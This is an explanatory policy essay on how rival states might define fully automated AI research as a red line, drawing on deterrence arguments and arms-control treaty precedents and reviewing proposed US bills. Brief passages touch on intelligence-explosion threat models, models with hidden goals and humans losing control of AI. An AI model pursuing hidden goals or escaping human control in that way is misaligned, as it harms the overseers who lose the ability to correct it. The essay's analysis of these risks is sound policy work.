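# Defining fully automated AI research as a threshold between states

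## Why states would need a definition of automated AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems by writing code, choosing and running experiments, training models and studying the results. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. AI R&D becomes fully automated once they run the whole process and progress no longer depends on any human contribution. Some researchers expect progress to speed up sharply at that point, because the AI systems being built would also do the research. A human researcher takes decades to train, but a developer could copy an AI researcher as often as its computing power allowed, run the copies day and night, and set each generation to building a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s, and people in the field still call it an "intelligence explosion".

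Nobody knows whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, finds decent evidence that AI systems are taking over more of the research, but much weaker evidence that AI capabilities are growing faster as a result. In the AI company Anthropic's own tests, its recent Mythos models were on a steeper trend than their predecessors, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no speedup as of August 2026. Even full automation might only maintain the current pace if computing power runs short or each discovery takes more effort than the last. Security planners, though, tend to prepare for what a rival might gain, and some have already proposed responses.

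### A threat of sabotage, and what would trigger it

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, could dominate all the others. They therefore expect any great power to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, and if every state knows this, each has little reason to start one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to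 AI.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence can mislead, because under MAIM a state acts before anyone has attacked it rather than retaliating afterwards. It relies on its own judgement of what is happening inside a foreign company's data centres. In a later essay, Hendrycks likened the scheme to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It therefore matters a great deal where states set the threshold, or "red line", at which the threatened consequences begin.

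"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) refers to "destabilizing" AI projects and defines an "intelligence recursion" as fully autonomous AI R&D, as opposed to today's AI-assisted kind. It illustrates this recursion with 10,000 copies of a single AI researcher, but doesn't specify the point at which a project becomes a target. Hendrycks later gave an example on X: "A fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He added that such a recursion would probably take months, and that a rival could detect and disrupt it.

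The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, critiqued the example in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The team used the deterrence literature to set out seven conditions for a threat to work, three of which concern the red line. A rival must be unable to do the feared thing without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to monitor whether the rival has crossed it, and the two sides must be able to communicate the line clearly, which in practice means interpreting it the same way.

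A line at full automation does poorly by these standards, partly because progress toward it is gradual. AI systems help researchers a little more with each release, so a state can advance by "salami slicing", in steps too small for anyone to single one out as the crossing. A developer can also get closer to automated research without aiming at it, since a model trained to be good at programming will also be better at AI R&D. Developers have trouble predicting what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. MIRI also found that the plan is circular, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of attack will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

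Other critics reached the same conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, and in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney find no equivalent in AI development. They ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws also rely on inexact words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some lines are too vague to be useful, such as a threat tied to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a term with no settled meaning. But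 they think a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI without human help would be a clear enough line.

If a laboratory had sent its researchers home and its models kept improving quickly, few governments would argue over the definition of automated AI research. In less extreme cases, comparisons with a failing power grid or the legal term "reasonable" are not much help. Both governments would know within minutes that a power grid was failing, but they would have no such clear event to go by here. Courts eventually decide what was "reasonable", but no court exists that both Washington and Beijing would obey on this matter. Each side can therefore interpret its own conduct generously and its rival's harshly.

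This problem also arises without MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for a RAND project on the geopolitics of advanced AI, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war. But parties that promise restraint have to specify what they will refrain from doing.

### The demand for a definition in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. By early August more than 1,300 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,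 and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter does not define automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described the wording as "notably careful and slightly vague", and vagueness may well have helped to gather signatures. A government that wanted to act on the letter's request would have to decide what it covers. Fist and colleagues offer a starting point in a footnote, where "automated AI R&D" means any use of AI to accelerate the work and "fully automated AI R&D" means that AI systems run the entire process. Every frontier company met the first definition when its engineers began using coding assistants, but the letter's signers still speak of automation as something in the future. A treaty that said only "automated" could therefore be read as forbidding either what everyone already does or nothing that yet exists.

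The same authors want "pacing" to begin with concrete thresholds, and one of their reasons is political. People who disagree about slowing AI down often do so because they disagree about how much acceleration is possible at all. Someone who thinks a dramatic speedup will never come loses little by agreeing to act if it does. But the two sides can make that agreement only if the condition is specific enough for both to know when it has been met. Legislators have begun to write such conditions, so far without numbers. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require reports on internal AI models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Some proposals now include a measurable trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, ties the trigger to increases in the rate of AI progress.

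### False alarms and missed crossings

A badly drawn threshold between nuclear powers could do more harm than the paperwork a badly drawn reporting rule produces. One state could attack a laboratory that had done nothing forbidden, or fail to act while a rival gains a lead too large to close. Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives an example of each error. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly and miss a powerful new model design.

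A little arithmetic shows how the two errors pull against each other. Let *p* be the probability, in a government's own estimate, that its rival has crossed the line. Let *M* be the cost of doing nothing when the rival has crossed, and *F* the cost of attacking when it has not. Leave everything else aside, including the real chance that the attack fails. Waiting then costs *pM* on average and attacking costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so attacking looks cheaper whenever

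*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A government that fears a missed crossing nine times as much as a needless attack would strike whenever it put the probability of a crossing above 10%. If its estimates were accurate, about nine in ten of the attacks it launched near that level would hit a state that had not crossed. The case for MAIM rests on *M*, the harm from a missed crossing, being nearly unlimited because the loser faces permanent domination. An *M* that large pushes the probability needed to justify a strike towards zero.

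*F* is not small either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so an attack low on the escalation ladder might lead directly to nuclear use. A target state that suspects its rival is about to strike also has a reason to strike first, and Arnold describes how each side's knowledge of this adds to the pressure on both. Evidence could calm such a situation if it were good enough to bring *p* close to zero for a laboratory that really is below the line, but no evidence can do that if the two governments disagree about where the line is.

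Where states draw the line matters as much as how sharp it is. MIRI's team regards the deployment of fully automated researchers as the last possible moment to react. Critics of MAIM have suggested that a recursion might finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if this left too little time to react. An earlier line needs a measure of partial automation, so that a treaty can specify a level below full automation. It also covers more ordinary work, which causes more false alarms.

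### Five tests for a measure

Whatever two governments decide to count has to be precise, close to the danger, hard to evade, visible to a rival, and acceptable to both sides.

A definition is precise if two governments with the same facts would reach the same answer. The phrase "fleet of thousands of AIs" is too vague for this. A thousand copies of one model could count as one AI or a thousand, and the phrase doesn't specify how much human checking would make the research less than fully automated.

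A more precise definition also tends to track the danger less closely, because what can be measured is usually a proxy. The danger here is that research accelerates so fast that neither rivals nor the developers themselves could keep up. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at leading companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviewees disagreed over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw the difficulty. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself, one of them said. For example, a model could reach a set score on a named benchmark without changing the pace of research at all. The sample was small and not random, but this argument doesn't depend on how many people made it.

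Once states attach consequences to a proxy, the people it constrains will look for ways around it. A laboratory might relabel its research as product development, split the work between subsidiaries, or keep an employee solely to give formal approval. A measure is harder to evade the more that staying below its threshold requires the laboratory to avoid the danger itself.

A rival must also be able to observe what the threshold measures, by its own means or through agreed inspection. Data centres are large and hot, and chips pass through a short supply chain, but a satellite can't detect who chose the next experiment. Even the quantities a rival can observe can mislead it about a state's AI capabilities. Arnold recalls that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, for considerably less than American frontier models cost, and that senior officials from both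 the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Acceptability is the last criterion on the list, but a measure that meets all the others still fails without it. The same definition would apply to the threats each government makes and the threats it faces. Neither will accept a line that its own companies cross in ordinary business, or one that only its rival can ever trigger. Field and colleagues heard from participants familiar with Chinese AI research that scepticism about intelligence explosions is widespread there, so it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a measure that makes sense only to people who already expect an explosion.

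### Example Lab

The table shows each measure applied to a single case, Example Lab, an invented company with invented figures. A research agent is an AI system that carries out AI R&D tasks over many steps by itself. Merged code is code that the company has accepted into its shared codebase.

| Feature of Example Lab | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Research staff | 1,000 people, each working 8 hours a day |
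| AI chips | 200,000, of which 20,000 run research agents |
| Kinds of AI R&D task | 60, of which AI does 54 |
| Merged code written by AI | 90% |

Example Lab has the fleet described in Hendrycks's example, because its 20,000 chips could plausibly run thousands of research agents at once. But states could disagree about whether its research is "fully automated". The company's own government would point to the 1,000 people who work there and the six kinds of task that AI does not do. An analyst on the other side would point to the 54 kinds that AI does, and suspect that the remaining six are formalities. They would agree on every figure in the table but disagree about whether progress at Example Lab still depends on those six kinds of task, which the table does not show.

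## How arms-control treaties turned vague concepts into countable limits

Arms-control negotiators have struggled with disagreements of this kind over warships, missiles and biological weapons for a century. They usually replaced the disputed term with something they could weigh, count or time. The results were mixed, and the failures are at least as useful as the successes to anyone defining automated AI research.

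### The weight of a warship

In the winter of 1921–22 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to stop a race to build "capital ships", the battleships and battlecruisers that dominated naval war. Any admiral could recognise a capital ship on sight, but the treaty needed an exact definition. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the treaty text in the State Department's series Foreign Relations of the United States, defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. The treaty also limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships.

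A ship's displacement changes with its load, so the negotiators also needed a standard way to measure it, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out. They settled on "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with its crew, ammunition, food and drinking water but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. They defined the ton as 2,240 pounds. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to cross oceans. Historians usually trace the 10,000-ton figure to Britain's newest large cruisers, which weighed slightly less than that and which Britain did not want to scrap.

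Few cruisers had come near 10,000 tons before 1922, but all five navies soon built them up to the treaty's limit, and the treaty set no total for the class. It also counted a ship as a carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*, that would not use up its carrier allowance. The powers closed this loophole in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the definition to any such vessel "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The same treaty gave cruisers their own definition and limits (official print, National Library of New Zealand).

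Some states also cheated. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers weighed well over 10,000 tons, and without inspections other governments could do little more than suspect it. Britain learned about one of them, the *Gorizia*, because it had to stop at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

The treaty's drafters had foreseen some evasions. They limited carriers to ten 8-inch guns so that, according to Naval Gazing, no one could add a flight deck to a battleship and call it a carrier. They also scheduled a conference for eight years after the treaty took effect to consider whether new technology required changes to it.

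### A "heavy" missile that nobody defined

Half a century later, American officials were worried about the throw-weight of the largest Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which is roughly the payload a missile can carry. The Defense Department's *SALT II*, a chapter of its official history, describes the fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with large payloads could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In the 1972 Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), both sides therefore promised not to convert launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) identifies the rule's target as missiles like the SS-9, then the biggest in the Soviet arsenal.

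The text of the agreement, available in NTI's *SALT I*, does not define a "heavy" ICBM because the Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation read out its own, which covered any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM in service on either side. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a considerably larger replacement for a light missile. According to the State Department's account in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the United States raised concerns about the missile's size in early 1975 but accepted that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, since the Soviet Union had made clear in 1972 that it rejected the American definition.

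Some in Congress felt misled, because officials had implied that the American statement settled the matter. Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner for such disputes, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that unilateral statements bind nobody and that the "spirit of the agreement" was "an American invention". A state that announced its own red line for automated AI research would be in a similar position. The announcement might still deter a rival, but the rival would have promised nothing and could go as far as its own reading of the words allowed.

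The two sides defined "heavy" in SALT II, seven years after the Interim Agreement. Under the text in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), an ICBM was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed when they signed. The parties also defined both weights and specified which devices on top of the missile counted as payload. The SS-19 had shown the need for a definition, but it was by then the heaviest light missile, so the new definition permitted it.

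A smaller dispute, over silos, shows that a numerical limit can still be ambiguous. In 1972 the parties agreed not to increase silo dimensions "significantly" and recorded a common understanding that this meant no more than 10–15%. They did not specify whether a silo could grow in both width and depth. Widening a cylinder by 15% increases its volume by about 32% (1.15² − 1), and deepening it by 15% as well raises the total increase to about 52% (1.15³ − 1). SALT II instead limited the increase in volume to 32% over the original and let each side choose the mix of width and depth.

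The larger problem was the choice of what to count. Graybeal told the senators that around 1966 American planners had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because launchers were easier to monitor. But one missile can carry several warheads that fly to separate targets, and SALT I did not limit the number of warheads. With the number of launchers frozen, both superpowers put more warheads on each missile. The Defense Department history concludes that this made the arms race worse, since an attacker could now destroy several warheads by hitting a single silo.

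### Counting bombers by convention

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited each side to 6,000 warheads. Neither government was willing to open every missile for the other, so they agreed on a counting rule, which assigns a number to an object whatever its true value. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each party counted the other's launchers of each type and multiplied by the number of warheads listed for that type in a shared database. Bombers were counted as carrying far fewer weapons than they could, and this discount grew under New START, the 2010 successor treaty.

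| Type of heavy bomber | Weapons it could carry | Warheads counted under START | Warheads counted under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | up to 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Soviet or Russian, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | up to 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Nuclear-armed, without such missiles | 16 or more | 1 | 1 |

The START figures of 10 and 8 applied only to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers with cruise missiles. According to the State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each additional bomber counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. A common argument for favouring bombers was that they are poor weapons for a surprise attack, because they take hours to arrive and a president can recall them. New START counted each bomber as one warhead for a more practical reason. Neither country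 keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector would have found none, and the parties needed what the Congressional Research Service calls "an arbitrary number".

Counting rules can also overstate what a state has deployed. The United States converted four submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, but each still counted under START as holding 24 nuclear missiles with 8 warheads apiece, which added 768 warheads that were no longer aboard. Both governments accepted totals they knew were wrong because each could calculate the other's total and get the same answer.

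Under these rules, the official count could differ from the actual number of weapons. A critic at New Paradigms Forum argued in *The "New START" Agreement* that, because of its bomber rule, the treaty might not reduce the number of deployed warheads at all. Between the two START treaties, Washington and Moscow had tried a limit without a shared definition. Their 2002 Moscow Treaty limited each side to 1,700–2,200 deployed strategic warheads and let each decide what that meant. The Americans included bomber weapons stored at the bombers' bases, and the Russians left them out. Such a mismatch is tolerable when neither side plans to act on the other's total, but it would be dangerous if crossing the limit invited an attack.

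New START's definitions worked well enough for the United States and Russia to complete their reductions by February 2018, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Lewis and Stein (2026) observe in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that this left the two countries with no bilateral limit on the weapons it covered for the first time in decades. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Russia had offered to keep the limits, while the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that the Kremlin was still calling for talks in late September.

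### A clear number that was hard to measure

Two states can agree on a numerical limit and still accuse each other of violations for years if they measure it differently. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a compromise that ruled out full-scale tests of the largest warheads but let weapons designers on both sides continue most of their work.

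Foreign seismometers could easily detect explosions of that size, but converting a tremor into kilotons takes a formula of this kind:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the site. American scientists had calibrated the formula in Nevada, where warm rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on colder and harder rock, so an identical explosion looked bigger from abroad. If *b* is 0.75, a typical value, a difference of 0.3 in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 377 kilotons.

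In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, while many seismologists thought the geology of the Soviet test site explained the seismic readings. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site by tracking how the shock wave crushed a cable in a nearby hole. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after its signing, along with a new protocol that allowed such measurements. The original negotiators had expected some imprecision and recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

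### A year's warning, in kilograms and centrifuges

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, uses a unit called the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material would justify an alarm. It is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, enough to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture. In the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer would need much less, which would mean that enough material for a bomb could go missing without reaching the IAEA's threshold.

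The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran started from a length of time. American officials feared that Iran could produce the uranium for a bomb before anyone was able to respond. They estimated this "breakout time" at two to three months and wanted at least a year. If *W* is the enrichment work one bomb requires, *n* the number of centrifuges, and *s* the work each centrifuge does in a year, then the breakout time in years is

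*T* = *W* / (*n* × *s*).

*W* is roughly 5,000 of the industry's standard units when enrichment starts from natural uranium, and Iran's basic centrifuge did a little under one unit a year. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 of these centrifuges, which would need about a year to do that much work. Starting from partly enriched uranium would have reduced *W*, so the deal also limited Iran's stock to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67%.

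IAEA inspectors repeatedly found Iran within these main limits until the United States left the deal in 2018. When Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019, the inspectors promptly confirmed it, and nobody disputed it. This is the closest precedent to the worry about automated AI research, which is also about how much time others would have to react.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

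Weight limits are little use for biological weapons, because a few grams of bacteria can multiply into a large batch within days, and vaccine makers need many of the same organisms. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore has no lists or amounts. It bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This wording covers organisms that nobody has created yet, but a government under suspicion can always offer a justification. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it, partly inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Soviet officials could say the laboratories were doing civilian work, and the convention created no inspectors to check.

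The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a purpose test with lists and inspections. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Three lists, called "schedules", determine which chemicals states must declare and how closely inspectors examine them. The first covers chemicals with almost no civilian use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.

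The ban extends beyond the lists. Chlorine is unlisted because industry uses large amounts of it, but using it against people in Syria still broke the convention. The nerve agents known as Novichoks were also unlisted when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The purpose test already covered them, and member states agreed the following year to add them to the first schedule. If a ban on fully automated AI research relied on purpose alone, it would have the same weakness as the biological convention, because a developer could relabel its research.

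### The drafters' tools

| Tool | How it works | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy below the danger point | Limits something measurable, at a level reached before the danger | 5,060 centrifuges in Iran | The level may be too high, or the danger may grow without the proxy |
| Counting rule | Gives every object of a type the same agreed number | 10 warheads per American cruise-missile bomber | The real quantity changes and the count does not |
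| Purpose test backed by lists | Bans a use, and lists the items to inspect most closely | Chemical Weapons Convention | Owners claim a permitted purpose |
| Agreed statement | Records what both sides take a word to mean | 10–15% for a "significant" increase in silo dimensions | It covers only the words the parties thought to define |
| Standing body | Gives disputes about new cases a regular place to go | Standing Consultative Commission | It can't force anyone to comply |

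*Alarming Soviet Developments*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an agreed statement as a clarification of the treaty text that both parties accept. Many SALT II articles have agreed statements, and some of these required a country to make its permitted objects look different from forbidden ones. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of the same type as one of its heavy bombers. To keep them out of the count, it agreed to give them visible features showing that they could not do a bomber's job. This put the burden of proof on the owner, and the United States could check by satellite. But SALT II banned systems for "rapid reload" of missile launchers without defining "rapid". The United States informally took it to mean anything under 24 hours.

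More detail is not always better. Graybeal warned the senators that exact limits can invite the other side to "design around" them, citing a ban on testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning against ballistic missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans suspected that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking missiles in flight. The Soviets denied any such test and argued that the treaty permitted radars for range safety, but the tracking stopped soon after the Americans complained. The loose wording probably helped, because the Americans could object without first proving that the radar had exceeded a technical limit. Stopping was also a small concession for Moscow. Loose wording did not restrain the SS-19, which was a major weapons programme.

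The Americans made that complaint in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two countries set up in 1972. It met in private at least twice a year and considered suspected violations and "situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could raise a question without accusing anyone. When the United States spotted new silos of an unfamiliar design, it asked about them and eventually accepted that they housed launch controls rather than missiles. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American silos hid the work inside. The Americans insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but cut their size by almost half and later stopped using them.

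The commission could not decide cases, however, and by the mid-1980s it had stopped resolving the serious ones. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, written after his October 1986 meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev, Ronald Reagan complained that extensive exchanges in the commission had failed to correct Soviet violations. START partly addressed deadlock with a default that would keep new designs from going uncounted during a dispute. A joint commission would decide how many warheads to count on missiles with a fundamentally new front section. Until it agreed, under the State Department text, the count would be the largest number tested on that type.

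### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these limits applied to physical objects, which take time to build and stay in place long enough for someone to inspect them. Under START, an ICBM began to count on the day it first left its factory, and a silo began to count no later than 12 months after digging started. A research agent is a running program, and there is no comparable moment to start counting it. A lab could start thousands of agents and shut them down within hours. The same model on the same chips might answer customers' questions one day and run experiments the next, so a rival would learn very little about research from a rule that assigned a number to each type of model.

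The missile treaties also depended on tests that outsiders could watch. A military is reluctant to rely on a missile it has never flown, and the other side could track the flight and count the warheads released. An AI developer can test a research agent inside its own data centre, where a foreign government can't observe the test.

A treaty that listed today's research tasks might also be out of date before anyone ratified it, because AI can change faster than states negotiate or review treaties. The superpowers took seven years to define a heavy missile, and the naval powers allowed eight before reviewing their treaty. In the hypothetical Example Lab, AI does 54 of the 60 kinds of research task, and a new model could raise that to 57 within a month with the same staff, buildings and chips.

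The Iranian calculation is the hardest to copy. Engineers knew how much work enrichment takes and how much of it a centrifuge does, so they could convert a number of centrifuges into months of warning. Nobody has an equation that converts a number of research agents into a pace of AI progress. A limit on agents could be as exact as the limit on centrifuges, but we could only guess how much warning time it would give.

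The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model in some respects. It covers an activity with legitimate uses, much of it in private companies, and its members can add to the lists of controlled chemicals without rewriting the ban. But its inspectors have a substance to sample. The nearest equivalent in AI research is the computing hardware, which is one reason to count computing power rather than agents.

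## Deciding which activities and organisations count

A treaty that counts computing power must first specify whose computers count and for which activities. Drafters would need to settle the same two points if they chose to count tasks, staff or code instead.

A broad definition of AI R&D can make a threshold easier to stay under, even though states may want one so that nothing dangerous escapes it. If the threshold is an amount, such as a number of chips running research agents, every activity added to the definition brings a laboratory closer to crossing it. If the threshold is full automation, every added activity delays the crossing, because AI systems must take over one more job before they run the whole process. For example, if the definition included running the staff canteen, a laboratory that had automated all its research would stay below the threshold until it had automated the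 canteen too.

### Where research begins and ends

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work into four stages, roughly following a more detailed breakdown by Epoch AI:

1. Coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue.
2. Designing experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data.
3. Running experiments. A large training run occupies many machines, and someone has to watch for failures and step in.
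4. Analysing the results, which may suggest new ideas.

One definition of AI R&D includes research on safety and security as well as research that makes AI more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI R&D as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". This covers data collection, new tools for AI models and the manufacture of better chips, while fundraising, hiring and office management fall outside the core. A team of agents searching a model for hidden goals would be doing AI R&D under the first definition, but under CSET's definition the work would count only if the results also made some model more capable.

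Chan and colleagues expect that as AI takes over more of the work, people may move to checking that the agents designed and ran their experiments correctly. Their list has no separate stage for checking, so two governments could disagree about whether a laboratory is fully automated if its staff only check the agents' work.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report for Apollo Research, divides AI R&D into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. It considers the handover complete only when no human does any of these. The decisions include what to investigate and whether to approve a step that is hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction and give these approvals. Under their definition, a company would not be fully automated if AI systems did all its research but its chief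 executive approved each release.

That definition suits Apollo's concern about humans losing control of AI. A rival state worries more about speed, and an approval that takes an afternoon barely slows research. A treaty between rivals should probably count the choice of research questions, which shapes all the work that follows, and exclude final approvals.

### The wording of American bills

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as potentially dangerous. Developers would have seven days to report evidence that such a model, "when unprompted", can "materially accelerate or automate the research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI systems. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on June 25, and the House referred it to the Energy and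 Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists the bill as "introduced".

The list of activities is broad, and "evaluation" brings in much of safety research. The other words are less helpful to a treaty drafter. "Materially" is not quantified, and "accelerate" alone could cover an ordinary coding assistant. "Unprompted" may exclude too much, because research agents normally work on someone's instructions. A developer could argue that it need not report a model that had automated an entire research programme on request. The duty to report also applies only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. American regulators and courts could settle what such words mean, but a treaty would have to define them.

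The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which Representative George Whitesides introduced in August, covers what AI has done as well as what it can do. Developers who sign agreements with the government to test their models before release would have to disclose, on request, how much AI contributed to building the model under test. The disclosure could include an estimate of how much of AI's contribution took place "without human review". Actual use is closer than capability to what a rival state fears. But the bill covers AI that helps to "facilitate or conduct" research, which could include almost any use of AI, and developers could report whatever metric they already keep.

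Other drafts focus on the direction of the work. A Senate bill, S. 4656, published by GovInfo, refers to "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful" systems. An amendment that the House Rules Committee posted in June covers AI that could "autonomously improve" AI capabilities, or substantially help to do so, in a way that risks certain listed harms. Representative Ro Khanna plans to go further and ban "self-improving AI" until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*. Such a ban would need especially careful wording, because AI models today rarely improve themselves in the literal sense. They help to build a separate successor model, so a company could say that none of its systems was self-improving.

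### Borderline activities

Chip design is a borderline case. Toner and colleagues count hardware work "inasmuch as" it improves AI, and Fist and colleagues list chip design and manufacturing among the tasks relevant to automating AI R&D. Better chips do speed up research. But chip factories employ thousands of people, so a definition that included them might not be met until years after AI had taken over all the software work. It would also cover manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments might not be parties to the treaty. A new chip usually takes years to get from design to mass production, so leaving hardware out would lose little warning time as long as the supply of chips is tracked under another clause.

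AI systems also write synthetic data, which makes up much of the material used to train their successors. At CSET's workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to produce about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. Chan and colleagues place data generation under experiment design, so it counts as AI R&D. But a model writing practice problems in bulk might use more chips than all the agents doing research, and a count of research-agent chips would then mostly measure data production. If the treaty left data generation out, a laboratory could avoid having almost any agent counted by describing it as a data generator. A reasonable compromise is to count the agents that decide what data to make and test whether it helps, and to treat the bulk writing as part of training.

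A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the size of each learning step, that developers fix before training starts. Software has searched for good settings automatically for well over a decade. Such a program runs an experiment, examines the result and picks the next experiment with no human involved, so a careless definition of automated AI research would cover routine work in any computer science department. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would begin with the United States and China, includes some large hyperparameter searches in its definition of a training run. That makes sense for a limit on training, where the concern is total computing power. A limit on automation should instead exclude programs that only search a range people have set, and include those that decide what to search for.

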